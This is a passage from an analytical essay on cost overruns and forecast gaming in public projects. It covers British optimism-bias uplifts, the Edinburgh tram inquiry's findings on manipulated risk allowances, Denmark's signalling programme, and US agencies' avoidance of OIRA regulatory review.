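To allow for general improvements in construction and estimating, Park also studied 68 American transport projects of similar size from the same years. Their sponsors used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws random values for a project's uncertain costs and adds them up to show the range of possible totals. The sponsors did not adjust the results using data from past projects. American rules called for P70 budgets, while British investment decisions used P50 budgets.

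Thirty-six of the American projects (53 per cent) finished within budget, when about 48 should have. Twenty-four of the British projects (62 per cent) did, when about 20 should have. The American shortfall is too large to be chance, but the British surplus could be, since a true success rate of 50 per cent would produce 24 or more successes about one time in ten. The American sponsors' simulations clearly understated the risks, while the British budgets were about as safe as they were supposed to be.

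The average overruns were much closer, at 5.3 per cent in Britain and 7.7 per cent in America. Because the American budgets were meant to be safer, Park recalculated the British results as if those projects had P70 budgets too. This added about 10 per cent to each budget and turned the British overrun into an average underspend of 4.7 per cent. The adjustment is reasonable, but it assumes that managers with 10 per cent more money would have spent none of the extra.

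Even after the adjustment, the evidence for a difference is modest. Park reported a 3.2 per cent probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large. That number matches a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in Britain's favour. A two-sided test on the same averages and spreads gives about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold. For roads alone, Park reported 8.5 per cent.

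The comparison also lacks American results from before 2003, so it can't show whether the gap opened when Britain adopted uplifts or was there already. Park assumed that the two countries had started out alike, partly because Flyvbjerg had found no significant difference in 2004 between 128 British roads and 44 roads in Denmark, Sweden and the United States. But the 2020 update, with 977 roads, found a difference between British and foreign roads on most of its tests.

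### A better forecast or a larger budget

If engineers estimate that a road will cost £100m and it ends up costing £120m, a treasury that approved £115m can plan better than one that approved £100m. But a better forecast would also distinguish the projects that will overrun badly from those that won't, which a uniform uplift can't do.

In Park's data, the British projects ranged from 58 per cent under budget to 176 per cent over. Their standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 27 for the American projects. These figures suggest that the uplifts brought the average overrun close to zero but left individual forecasts unreliable, although Park argued that they made forecasts more stable.

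*Optimism Bias Study*, by De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a much larger sample of 2,050 projects by Network Rail, which owns Britain's main railway network. They finished the work in 2015, and the government published it in 2017. Most of the projects were small renewals, and the median cost was £509,000. Network Rail normally added about 60 per cent to the base estimate at a project's first stage and 40 per cent at the second. Once the design was further advanced, it used the average result of a risk simulation instead.

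Final costs were 7 per cent above these forecasts on average. At the first stage, the average overrun was 3 per cent, and 78 per cent of projects cost no more than forecast. Projects that Network Rail ran alone were on target on average, but those it carried out with a consortium of other companies overran by 12 per cent. The standard allowances were about right for the whole group but too small for the more complex projects.

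The study provides little evidence about the large schemes where the political pressure is greatest. It left out the 2014–19 programme of rail improvements because, the Department for Transport explained, the programme had not finished and so had no final costs. Ministers asked a board member to investigate the planning of this same programme in the department's *Bowe review*. De Reyck and colleagues also removed records with overruns above 500 per cent or underspends of more than 50 per cent, which they attributed to data errors or major changes in what a project was meant to deliver.

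### When managers spend the allowance

Another possibility is that a budget looks accurate because managers spend whatever they have. Flyvbjerg warned of this in the 2004 guidance that introduced the transport uplifts. He wrote that some budgets would now be larger than needed, and that a project team that regarded the extra money as its own would have less reason to control costs. For example, a team that could build a road for £108m but has £115m may add better lighting or argue less with the contractor. If it spends the full £115m, the final cost matches the forecast, but the public has paid £7m more than necessary.

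The rail study hints at such behaviour. For 26 per cent of projects, the final cost was identical to the first-stage forecast. Some forecasts should be nearly right, but a quarter being exactly right is surprising when design has barely begun. De Reyck and colleagues suggested that managers might have spent money unnecessarily to reach the budget, or cut projects back when they reached it. Either would make final costs cluster at the budget, much as theory predicts forecasts will cluster at an approval threshold. The matches could also be clerical, since De Reyck and colleagues found many errors in the database and staff may have entered one number twice.

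Other results suggest that managers do return unspent money. More than half of the rail projects cost less than their first forecast, and 62 per cent of Park's British projects finished within budget, with a median underspend of almost 5 per cent. Some managers may have used up allowances that they didn't need, but clearly not all of them did.

De Reyck and colleagues recommended keeping uplifts out of individual project budgets. Officials would use the uplifted estimate to check that a scheme was still worth building, and hold the extra money centrally for the projects that turned out to need it. Holding it centrally can be cheaper. Suppose a government plans 100 railways with base estimates of £100m each. On the 2020 figures, giving every railway its own P80 budget means setting aside £6bn for overruns. The average overrun is 30 per cent, so a central fund of £3bn should roughly cover all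 of them, as long as the same shock doesn't hit every project.

If a central fund holds the uplift and managers receive only the base estimate, most projects will exceed their budgets, even when the government forecast the total cost correctly. If managers also receive the uplift, overruns will be smaller, but some projects may cost more than they needed to. Researchers comparing overruns before and after a mandate therefore need to know who controlled the contingency in each period, which Park's data don't record.

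### Kahneman and Flyvbjerg on deliberate understatement

Park concluded that uplifts had overcome strategic misrepresentation as well as honest optimism. Flyvbjerg had doubted that they could, but Kahneman wrote to Park in 2015 that reference class forecasting should reduce every kind of bias, provided that independent agencies carried out a reality check. He reasoned that the method bases estimates on recorded outcomes and so bypasses the judgement of the people involved.

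This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "optimism bias". According to Park, Kahneman used the term for anything that makes a forecast too optimistic, including deceit, while Flyvbjerg reserved it for honest error. But there is also a substantive disagreement about what happens when a forecaster doesn't want to be corrected.

In the British procedure, the promoter still supplies the base estimate and so can influence the forecast. An independent analyst could instead forecast a railway's cost from the cost per kilometre of completed railways, without using the promoter's estimate. Kahneman's argument best fits this second kind of forecast.

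Even so, an uplift can correct deliberate understatement, so Kahneman's optimism is justified unless promoters respond by submitting lower estimates. Flyvbjerg's doubts are justified for the promoters who do.

On the practical remedy they were close, since Flyvbjerg also wanted independent reviewers, who would make it harder for promoters to adapt.

Park's results don't settle which of them was right about British promoters, because the data don't separate honest errors from deliberate ones and the base estimates can't be worked out from the budgets. Overruns would have been small if promoters had been sincere optimists all along, had kept understating costs by the usual amount, or had lowered their estimates by less than the uplift added.

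Park did offer one indirect argument, that private investors have less reason to flatter their own projects, so a method that curbs misrepresentation should help them least. Average overruns on privately financed projects rose from 1 to 9 per cent. But the earlier review included only 11 such projects and the later one only 8. Mott MacDonald's 1 per cent also covered only the public client's extra payments, as a share of the contract price, and left out any overrun that the private builder absorbed.

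### Evidence on shading

Park cites Stephen Jenner's 2016 book on managing groups of projects for the risk of shading, where planners become more optimistic once they know that officials will adjust their forecasts. Park presents this argument about incentives as a possible drawback, but gives no figures and did not test it.

There is better evidence that promoters worked backwards from a target before the mandate. Mott MacDonald reported that on several occasions "costs had been aimed at the figure necessary to obtain approval". When officials capped a project's cost, promoters sometimes waited and funded the rest of the work from later years' budgets. Promoters who did this would know how to respond to an uplift, though its review can't show that they did.

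An article published by LSE makes a different accusation about High Speed 2, a planned railway whose estimated cost rose from £50bn to £106bn. It argues that the adjustments for optimism were consistently too low because officials claimed to have already identified the relevant risks. This would reduce the correction rather than the base estimate. The Department for Transport has said that High Speed 2 doesn't use percentage uplifts and instead relies on detailed risk assessments and the final costs of other projects.

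To detect shading, researchers need to know whether overruns against the base estimate grew after 2004, as the theory predicts. The two sets of evidence behind the transport uplifts seem to allow this comparison. The table's last column shows what the median overrun would have become if every promoter had fully offset the 2004 median uplift and nothing else had changed.

| Type of project | Number of projects, 2004 and 2020 | Median overrun, 2004 and 2020 | 80th-percentile overrun, 2004 and 2020 | Median predicted by full shading |
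|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 and 977 | 15% and 16% | 32% and 47% | 32% |
| Railways | 46 and 355 | 40% and 19% | 57% and 60% | 96% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 and 117 | 23% and 20% | 55% and 62% | 51% |

None of the medians comes near the prediction, and two of them fell. The 80th percentiles all rose, as one would expect if a minority of promoters had shaded their estimates heavily. At first sight, the figures rule out shading by every promoter, but some may have done it.

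The 2020 data can't show whether forecasts became more accurate after Britain required uplifts, because most of the projects never faced a British uplift. The road records go back to 1954 and the bridge and tunnel records to 1927. Only 18 of the 355 railways are British, and the railway records end in 2011, which left little time to approve and build a line after the mandate. The 2020 consultants also removed contingency from the original estimates, while in 2004 Flyvbjerg didn't know how much contingency the estimates contained. Removing it makes the measured overruns larger, which could by itself explain the rise at the 80th percentile.

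British roads offer the best remaining chance of a test, but a good deal of shading could go unnoticed even there. The 2020 update covers 202 roads, with a median overrun of 18 per cent, an average of 20 per cent and an 80th percentile of 37 per cent. If these include the 128 roads from 2004, at most 74 are new. Suppose the older roads overran by 20 per cent on average and all 74 others came after the mandate. If promoters had offset the whole 15 per cent uplift on those 74, their average overrun would have been 38 per cent, and the average for all 202 would be about 27 per cent. If they had offset half of it, the overall average would be about 23 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from the reported 20 per cent. The consultants also excluded the highest and lowest 5 per cent of results from their averages, which would remove a few severe cases of shading.

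Railway uplifts have a longer history and show no sign of spiralling upward. Mott MacDonald's work led to a first-stage uplift of 66 per cent. In 2009 the consultancy Halcrow recommended 66 per cent for renewals and 55 per cent for improvements to the network, and in 2015 De Reyck and colleagues recommended 66 and 60 per cent. If promoters had fully offset the first uplift, the next should have been about 176 per cent.

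The 2015 figures are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because Network Rail had not recorded its base estimates separately. De Reyck and colleagues inferred them by assuming that staff had added the standard 60 per cent at the first stage. Since final costs were only 3 per cent above the forecasts, this calculation was bound to give an overrun of about 65 per cent. If a forecast was £1.6m and the final cost £1.65m, for example, the method infers a base estimate of £1m. But if the estimator had actually started with £1.2m and added a third, the overrun against the base estimate would be under 40 per cent. The study can therefore show whether the final forecasts were accurate, but not whether anyone skewed the base estimates.

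Promoters could also have switched from underestimating costs to overestimating benefits, which also improves the benefit-cost ratio. The Treasury's mandate covered costs, schedules and benefits, but according to Park, the Department for Transport applied reference class forecasting only to costs. The 2020 update shows no clear sign of such a switch on British roads, where traffic on 219 schemes was on average only 1 per cent below forecast. British railways attracted 10 per cent fewer passengers than forecast, but that figure comes from only 14 projects. Both figures also combine schemes from before and after the mandate.

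A cleaner test would compare base estimates with final costs for British schemes approved shortly before and after August 2004, when local authorities had to start using the uplifts. It would measure every scheme from the same stage and keep contingency separate. In their 2021 peer review, De Reyck and colleagues asked for part of this, a statistical comparison of forecasts with actual costs since 2004. They understood that the consultants behind the 2020 update had also studied how overruns changed over time, and asked them to comment on any trend, but the update does not report one.

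## Two large projects where the procedure did not prevent failure

Unlike comparisons across dozens of projects, emails and testimony can sometimes show why a particular estimate was too low. Both are plentiful for the Edinburgh tram, because a public inquiry investigated why it cost so much more than planned.

The City of Edinburgh Council had £545m, £500m of it from Scottish ministers, to build a tram line from the airport through the city centre to Newhaven. According to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*, trams began running in May 2014, almost three years late, on a shorter line that ended in the city centre. The inquiry's best estimate of the cost was £835.7m. With the later extension to Newhaven, the line will have cost more than £1bn.

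The council lacked the expertise to manage the work, so it gave the job to tie Limited, a company it owned, which had never delivered a major project either. But tie did have a risk manager, a risk register, computer simulations and outside reviewers.

### How the company calculated its risk allowance

The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and Optimism Bias* begins with the company's quantitative risk analysis. For each listed risk, staff estimated its probability and its lowest, highest and most likely cost, after accounting for what they planned to do about it. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the risks into a range of possible total costs, and the company used the P90 figure as its allowance.

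Suppose a project faces two independent risks. One has a 50 per cent chance of adding £10m to the cost, and the other has a 20 per cent chance of adding £30m. There is a 40 per cent chance that neither occurs, a 40 per cent chance that only the first does, a 10 per cent chance that only the second does and a 10 per cent chance that both do. An allowance of £10m is therefore enough 80 per cent of the time, and £30m, the P90 allowance, is enough 90 per cent of the time. If the staff had put the probability of the second risk at 10 per cent, the P90 allowance would have been only £10m. A single judgement can therefore change the allowance a great deal, and the allowance includes nothing for risks that nobody thought of.

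In December 2007 the council approved a final business case that estimated the cost at £498m, including a P90 risk allowance of just under £49m. Most construction projects budget at P80 or lower, so this looked cautious. The available funding exceeded the estimate by another £47m.

The allowance depended on the company's plan for controlling risk, which was to finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before it signed the main construction contract. Bidders could then price a known design on a clear site. Yet in October 2007, in the first version of the business case, the company had acknowledged that the design would not be finished in time and that work on the pipes and cables would continue until winter 2008. The allowance was still based on both being largely complete. The inquiry found that the company should have told the council clearly that the risks had changed, and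 reconsidered whether the tram was affordable and worth building. Instead, the company concentrated on getting the contracts signed.

### Pipes and cables

The utilities work shows how a conventional procedure can produce a poor estimate without anyone manipulating it. In December 2007 the company expected to pay about £51.5m to move the pipes and cables, and added a risk allowance of just under £11.5m. The work overran by about £50m, more than four times the allowance.

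Utility companies had incomplete records of what lay under the streets. Nobody could tell how much work there would be, so the contract set rates for the work instead of a fixed price. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry found that the tram company had planned for about 14 months of work and later for 18, although Manchester and Birmingham had needed about two years for much shorter stretches of street. When the work fell behind, the company issued new timetables that assumed a pace the contractor had never achieved. One 700-metre stretch of street still had 302 pipes and cables in the way in 2011.

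Reference class forecasting relies on evidence like that from Manchester and Birmingham, whereas the company's risk analysis relied on the judgement of its own staff. The inquiry found no fault with the choice of P90 or with how the company had identified and quantified risks for the final business case. It attributed the low figures to the fallibility of such analysis.

Outside reviewers had mostly been favourable too. The Office of Government Commerce, a UK government body that reviewed large public projects, called the company's risk monitoring "impressive" in autumn 2007, though it noted that the project board's actions did not always reflect the risks on the register. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, judged the company's work on risk typical of similar projects at the time. Transport Scotland, the national transport agency, was more sceptical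 and told the company that the 12 per cent allowance in an earlier draft seemed optimistic for a rail project. The company replied that it had a defined process for managing risk and that its contracts made the tram less risky than an ordinary rail project.

### How the allowance shrank

If a contractor agrees to bear a risk in return for an extra £5m, the client can legitimately move £5m from its risk allowance to the contract price. In December 2007 the company negotiated in Wiesbaden with the firms that were going to build the line and thought it had made such a deal, but the written agreement left almost all the risk of the unfinished design with the company. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry accepted that nobody at the company understood this at the time. A senior manager, Mr McGarrity, responded "ALARM BELLS ALL OVER THE PLACE" when someone suggested adding £25m for design changes.

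On 11 February 2008 McGarrity sent a revised budget to the risk manager, Mr Hamill. Expected costs had risen by a net £18.65m since the business case, and the new budget cut the risk allowance by the same amount, to £30.32m, so the total did not change. Most of the cut came from reducing the allowance for procurement risks to zero, although the company was still three months from signing the contracts.

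Hamill objected the same day that the company was reducing the allowance "while the risk has not actually been transferred or closed". McGarrity told the inquiry that the cuts reflected the Wiesbaden deal and a later agreement. The inquiry found that neither agreement justified the cuts and that their real purpose was apparently to present the price as within budget. The council had let its chief executive authorise the contracts only if the price was consistent with the business case, so the company had a reason to keep the total unchanged.

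The company next lowered the confidence level for the allowance from P90 to P80. On 28 February Hamill calculated that the allowance would be £31m at P90 and £28m at P80. He expected the council to be uncomfortable with P80 and recommended "manipulating the current information to an acceptable P90 figure" instead. The company's risk report for the period ending 1 March used P80 anyway. The inquiry would not have objected if the company had used P80 from the beginning, but the company switched after the council had approved the project and did not draw the council's attention to the change. The company didn't run the analysis again after 1 March, although its board learned in March that the utilities work was three weeks behind schedule and in April that it was six weeks behind.

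The last change came after the company had signed the contracts on 14 May. Contractors had demanded more money at the last minute, and managers wanted to recover part of it by taking £1.3m off the allowance for delays. Formulas in the spreadsheet linked the risks, so Hamill could not reduce one without altering the others. He replaced the formulas with typed numbers and told his colleagues by email that he had "pockled" the spreadsheet, using a Scots word that implies minor dishonesty. He wrote that this would help get the result past the council, "as I doubt they will notice what I have done". Two weeks later he sent the council the altered file without mentioning the change. The inquiry concluded that he had intended to conceal it and that the colleagues who received his email knew this.

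### How the uplift disappeared

An optimism bias uplift is based on the record of finished projects, so it should have been a check on the company's own judgement. The method was not new to Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg had described the planning of the city's Tram Line 2 as the first use of reference class forecasting in project management.

In a draft business case in 2005, the company classed the tram as standard civil engineering, which gave it a starting uplift of 44 per cent. The company wrote that it had taken advice from Mott MacDonald, which had written the review. But the standard category rested on only three projects, all of them roads, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier considered the tram non-standard, which would have meant 66 per cent. The available funding was then 54 per cent above the base estimate. That was enough to cover the 44 per cent uplift, but not 66 per cent or the 57 per cent that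 the 2004 transport guidance gave for railways at P80. The company's risk manager at the time, Mr Bourke, had read that guidance, but the company did not use it. He told the inquiry that the allowance for a non-standard project "would just compromise the deliverability of the system".

The company then reduced the 44 per cent to 24 per cent, based on its own judgement of how well it was managing its risks. The Treasury's guidance allowed such reductions, but the engineering consultancy Arup had warned in 2004 that the company's case for them was weak.

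By the end of 2006 the company had dropped the uplift. It argued that a P90 allowance was stricter than the usual calculation with an uplift. Bourke testified that the company had invested so heavily in understanding its risks that staff believed this was the best approach. But if staff are too optimistic about each risk, the P90 figure will be too optimistic as well.

The company's claim was also wrong on its own numbers. For a project at the final stage, the guidance called for the average result of the risk analysis plus an uplift of 6 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier applied this to the main line and a planned branch, which the company expected to build together for £580m:

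- base estimate: £528.4m
- average risk: £38.6m
- 6 per cent of their sum: £34.0m
- total allowance required: £38.6m + £34.0m = £72.6m.

The company's P90 allowance was £51.6m. The company said in the business case that it had settled the matter in consultation with Transport Scotland. The inquiry found no record of any approval and judged the statement misleading.

However, following the guidance would have added only £21m, far less than the eventual overrun. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that 6 per cent was too low, and his 2004 railway data suggested an uplift of about 70 per cent at P90. Even the P80 figure of 57 per cent would have raised the £449m base estimate for the main line to £705m, far more than the council had. Flyvbjerg was partly defending his own work on the 2004 guidance. The company could also point out that nearly all of its base estimate came from bid prices, which should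 be more reliable than early estimates. But his figures were much closer to the final cost, and the inquiry recommended that governments revise their guidance.

### Error, box-ticking or gaming

The inquiry did not divide the company's conduct into error, box-ticking and gaming, but its findings support a rough classification.

| Step | Closest category | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Classing the tram as standard civil engineering, 2005 | Probably gaming | The risk manager said a higher allowance would endanger the scheme |
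| Reducing the uplift from 44 to 24 per cent, 2005 | Error | Official guidance invited reductions based on judgement |
| Dropping the uplift, 2006 | Error, possibly gaming | Staff trusted their analysis, but the company also seemed to want a lower estimate |
| Allowing £11.5m for utilities, 2007 | Error | The process was appropriate but the estimates were wrong |
| Keeping the same allowance after the plan had slipped, 2007 | Box-ticking | The company knew that the design would be unfinished but did not reassess the risk |
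| Believing that the Wiesbaden deal transferred risk, 2007 | Error | Nobody at the company understood the agreement |
| Cutting the allowance to offset higher prices, February 2008 | Gaming | The risk manager objected, and the risks remained |
| Switching from P90 to P80, by March 2008 | Gaming | The company made the change late and did not explain it to the council |
| Not rerunning the analysis before signing, spring 2008 | Box-ticking | The company had reports of growing delays |
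| Typing over the formulas, May 2008 | Gaming | The risk manager wrote that he hoped to avoid scrutiny |

The dropped uplift is the hardest step to classify. The inquiry had "the impression" that the company wanted to avoid an uplift because of its effect on the estimate, which is weaker than a finding of intent. Bourke's confidence may have been sincere, and optimism bias would produce that kind of confidence. The February cut may also have been partly an honest mistake, since the company still misunderstood what it had agreed in Wiesbaden. But Hamill had warned in writing that the risks remained, and nobody gave him evidence to the contrary.

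The three steps that look most clearly like gaming together cut the allowance by about £23m. The tram went roughly £290m over its £545m budget, so they directly account for less than a tenth of the overrun. The inquiry blamed the failure mainly on the company not following its own plan to finish the design and clear the utilities first. It accepted that an honest allowance would still have been far too small. But an honest allowance would have given the council a chance to renegotiate the contract, shorten the line or add checks before committing. The inquiry also thought that the attitude behind the cuts contributed materially to the overrun.

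### Denmark's signalling programme

Denmark made reference class forecasting mandatory for transport projects soon after Britain did. One of the first large projects to use it was the Signalling Programme, a plan to replace all the signalling on the national railway. Rail Net Denmark, the state body responsible for the tracks, estimated the project's cost and was also going to manage it. Parliament granted 23.6bn kroner (about €3.2bn) in January 2009.

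In November 2015 Rail Net Denmark announced that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, its chief financial officer and the programme's director soon resigned. Over the next two years the new managers announced that the project would use up its reserve of 4.3bn kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019), the source for this account, concludes that reference class forecasting had not produced an accurate estimate.

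For his thesis, *Risk Management in large Danish public capital investment programmes*, Themsen (2014) spent much of five years following risk management on the Signalling Programme. The government had required all large transport projects to manage risk without specifying how, and the programme was the pilot. Themsen found that the risk register systematically left out some uncertainties that people on the project considered relevant. He attributed this to the tools they were using, which determined what could count as an acceptable risk.

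The people involved also wanted different things from the register. Project managers wanted help thinking through their problems and didn't much mind if the recorded risks grew. The finance ministry and the national auditors did mind, because growing risks suggested that the project was becoming less certain. That kind of scrutiny gives project managers a reason to record fewer risks, even if nobody asks them to.

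A reference class forecast also involves choices. Someone has to decide which finished projects resemble a nationwide signalling replacement and which base estimate to correct. Themsen goes further, using actor-network theory, a sociological approach that treats a cost estimate as the joint product of people, organisations, documents and tools. On this view, nobody can make an estimate without selecting and interpreting, which he counts as bias, so a method that promises to bypass human judgement can't do so.

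Themsen is right that the choices matter, since a £100m rail estimate becomes a P50 budget of £112m or £140m depending on which of the two British reference classes for rail is used. But a forecast can depend on human choices at every step and still be more accurate than the one it replaces. If that railway ends up costing £130m, either budget is closer than the uncorrected estimate. Themsen uses "bias" for any perspective that shapes an estimate, while uplifts are meant to correct errors that tend to run in one direction.

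It is also unclear how badly the cost forecast failed. Rigsrevisionen (2017), Denmark's national audit office, put the investment at about 19bn kroner and the extra cost of the delays at about 4.4bn. The total, 23.4bn, was almost exactly what parliament had granted, so the reserve seems to have been large enough, at least on the figures available in early 2017. The schedule forecast was much worse. And because the managers were also scaling back the project, comparing its cost with the original estimate makes the estimate look more accurate than it was.

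The auditors blamed poor management. Rail Net Denmark had relied on incorrect and misleading information about progress and costs, and had failed to revise its schedules when the work fell behind. The transport ministry had not challenged Rail Net Denmark enough, and was still telling parliament in mid-2016 that it expected the programme to finish on time. No forecast made in 2009 could have prevented this mismanagement, but reference classes include badly managed projects, so a forecast based on them should allow for some of it.

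### Single cases and averages

One failed project can't show that a method makes forecasts worse on average. Even an accurate P90 budget should be too small for one project in ten, and Flyvbjerg and Budzier acknowledged that Edinburgh could have been that project. They put its overrun at 52 per cent after inflation, which was not extraordinary, since about 6 per cent of the light rail projects in their data had overrun by 143 per cent or more.

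The wider literature is more favourable to reference class forecasting than Themsen's study. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 papers published between 2001 and 2025 in *Reference class forecasting* and found generally positive results, with important caveats. The method made cost forecasts more accurate in one of the largest samples, 420 public buildings in Turkey. A study of Icelandic roads found no clear need for it, perhaps because existing forecasts were fairly accurate.

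But many of these studies applied the correction to projects that had already finished. The people who made the original estimates didn't know anyone would correct them, so they had no reason to lower the estimates first. Such studies can show how accurate a correction would be if nobody reacted to it. To see how people react, it helps to study a live project.

Edinburgh also shows that the usual statistics can fail to reveal gaming. The February 2008 cut left the total at £498m, so it would not show up in a database that recorded only the total. Comparing the final cost with the base estimate would be misleading, because moving £18.65m from the allowance into expected costs raised the base estimate from £449m to about £468m. With the £776m that the council originally reported as the final cost, that change reduces the overrun from 73 to 66 per cent, as if the company had become better at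 estimating. What had happened was clear only from Hamill's emails.

Cases like these can't show how common such conduct is, because researchers and inquiries usually study projects that have gone wrong. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry acknowledged that it had concentrated on the risks the company mishandled rather than those it managed well. Governments rarely order a public inquiry into a project that finishes on time and on budget, so there is no comparable record of companies that left their allowances alone.

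## Cost-benefit rules in the United States and Britain

American regulation offers a larger sample than a few inquiries into failed projects, because federal agencies send hundreds of draft rules a year to one White House office. The office keeps a public log of the rules it reviews, whether or not anything goes wrong.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) began reviewing regulations in 1981, when President Reagan ordered agencies to send it all their proposed and final rules, which came to more than 2,000 a year. In 1993 President Clinton confined review to "significant" rules, and OIRA has since usually reviewed between 500 and 700 a year. A rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100m or more, conflict with another agency's plans, alter the budgetary impact of benefits, grants, fees or loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues. The agency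 proposes whether each planned rule is significant, and OIRA decides.

Only rules that OIRA calls "economically significant", meaning those that reach the $100m threshold, need a full cost-benefit analysis that also compares alternatives. The threshold applies separately to benefits, costs and transfers (payments from one group to another). As Nou (2013) explained in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, a rule with $100m a year in benefits reaches it, but a rule with $50m in benefits and $49m in costs does not.

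Agencies have good reasons to stay below the threshold. A full analysis typically costs $1m to $2m, and review can take 90 days or more. OIRA may also want changes, and more than 90 per cent of economically significant rules change during review.

### Ways round the review

*Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) lists a dozen ways an agency might escape or weaken review. The simplest is to understate a rule's impact. *OIRA Avoidance*, a student note in the Harvard Law Review (2011), draws on an account of this tactic from Donald Arbuckle, a former acting head of OIRA. He thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was especially good at it because it tended to use the low end of the range of possible costs. If the range is $80m to $160m, an agency can report $80m and avoid the full analysis without stating a false number.

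An agency can also make costs harder to estimate. In 1988 the Department of Health and Human Services was preparing to make clinics separate their abortion services from federally funded family planning. Critics said the cost of separation called for a full analysis. The department replaced its fixed requirement with a case-by-case test that weighed several factors, and then argued that the costs were too speculative to analyse.

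An agency can split a rule so that each part falls below the threshold. A rule with an annual impact of $150m could become two rules of $75m each. Mendelson and Wiener doubted that this was worth the trouble. The agency has to prepare two proposals, opponents can attack each one separately, and any affected company can alert OIRA. The two halves may still be reviewed, since more than 80 per cent of the rules that OIRA reviews are selected for reasons other than economic impact. OIRA has also taken precautions against splitting. For a time, the EPA agreed to submit any rule with an impact above $25m.

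Agencies can issue guidance instead of a rule. Guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or intends to apply it, and companies often follow it even though it isn't legally binding. In 2011 the health department used guidance to set out which medical services counted as essential under the Affordable Care Act. OIRA reviewed the document, but critics complained that the department had avoided the cost-benefit analysis that a rule would have needed. Mendelson and Wiener found that OIRA's records for 1998 to 2013 listed at most eight documents a year with "guidance" in the title, compared with hundreds of rules.

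An agency can also combine rules instead of splitting them. It sends OIRA many at once, or packs several into one long document, hoping that overworked reviewers will look less closely at each. OIRA will notice, and can take longer to review them.

Finally, agencies can withhold information that their reviewers don't have. Suppose a rule has net benefits of $50m a year and a less strict version would have $70m. If the agency leaves the less strict version out of its analysis, the rule looks like the best choice, even if every figure in the analysis is correct.

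Mendelson and Wiener argued that scholars had worried most about the tactics OIRA was best placed to catch. The same officials deal with each other year after year, so an agency that splits a rule or misuses guidance can expect closer scrutiny of its next proposal. Mendelson and Wiener thought agencies were more likely to get away with making policy through enforcement cases and legal settlements, which OIRA doesn't normally see. They acknowledged that this was conjecture, but it fits the theory of audits, in which the chance of detection matters as much as the penalty.

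Detection can also depend on luck. In 1993 Sally Katzen, then head of OIRA, learned from the Washington Post that the Department of Agriculture planned to require safety labels on meat and poultry. The rule would plainly cost far more than $100m, and OIRA had not seen it. Her office told the department to withdraw the rule or submit it, and the department promptly submitted it. Most known attempts at avoidance, like this one, are known because they failed.

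### The rules that OIRA reclassified

Katzen and Arbuckle disagreed about how often agencies did such things on purpose. Arbuckle thought agencies behaved strategically, though not every time, because they also wanted to keep OIRA's trust. Katzen attributed most of it to miscalculation and said agencies had largely failed to avoid review while she was in charge. Much of Arbuckle's experience dated from the Reagan-era system, in which the $100m threshold mattered more.

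*OIRA Avoidance* tried to settle the question with data from 2000 to October 2010. Twice a year, agencies publish their planned rules in the Unified Agenda and say whether they expect each one to be economically significant. The author took OIRA-reviewed rules from three agencies and compared OIRA's classification of each with the agency's label in the rule's first Agenda entry.

| Agency | Rules examined | Counted as moving up from a lower or undetermined label | Share |
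|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 78 | 16 | 21% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Department of the Interior | 22 | 4 | 18% |

The EPA count leaves out ten other rules that also moved up, because OIRA could review them on other grounds anyway.

Two patterns seemed to suggest that the labeling was strategic. Of the 11 EPA rules that OIRA reviewed in 2001, when George W. Bush succeeded Clinton, five had moved up from a lower label. The author suggested that officials remaining from the Clinton administration might have been trying to protect their rules from the new one. At the Department of the Interior, the four rules that changed category concerned oil and gas royalties, oil shale, offshore energy and abandoned mines. These were all more contentious than the routine rules on hunting migratory birds, none of which changed category.

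But the first Agenda entry is a poor guide to what an agency was trying to do, because an agency may list a rule before it has decided what the rule will require or worked out its cost. Mendelson and Wiener pointed out that the important label is the one the agency proposes when it submits the rule to OIRA, which the note did not examine. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, told agencies in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* that the earlier labels were "preliminary and non-binding".

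The way the author chose the rules also makes understatement look more common than it was. Only five of the 78 EPA rules moved down from an initial label of economically significant, against 26 that moved up, including the ten that the author left out of the count. If errors in both directions had been equally likely to appear in the sample, an imbalance at least this large in favour of upward moves would have occurred by chance only about once in 10,000 times. They were not equally likely to appear, however, because the EPA sample came from completed reviews of economically significant rules. Suppose honest mistakes put ten rules too low and ten too high, and OIRA corrects all 20. A sample of rules that ended up above the threshold will include the first ten and miss the others. (Five did get in, probably because OIRA reviews many rules more than once and the label can change between reviews.)

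The author also considered a rival explanation, based on the courts. Companies and campaign groups often sue over new regulations, and a rule is easier to defend if the White House's economists have checked it. An agency that fears losing in court may therefore choose to have OIRA review a rule, while one that expects to win may not bother. On this account, agencies still act strategically, but sometimes by seeking review. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* (Graham and Noe, 2026) argued that this incentive is growing, because judges increasingly strike down rules when agencies ignored the costs.

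Every rule the author counted as possible avoidance ended up above the threshold, so these were at most failed attempts. The author acknowledged that the method could not detect successful attempts.

### Larger studies

Alex Acs and Charles Cameron looked for avoidance in the output of 25 agencies from 1995 to 2010. If agencies were splitting rules to escape scrutiny, those that OIRA scrutinised more closely should have proposed fewer large rules and more small ones. Mendelson and Wiener report that the number of small rules rose with scrutiny, but the number of large ones did not fall significantly. Acs and Cameron found no clear evidence of splitting.

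They called their own measure coarse, and it could easily miss occasional splitting. OIRA reviewed an average of 12 economically significant EPA actions a year in the period the Harvard note covers. If the EPA had split one such rule a year, the annual total would have fallen by only about 8 per cent, well within normal variation. The study is better evidence against widespread splitting than against splitting in a few important cases.

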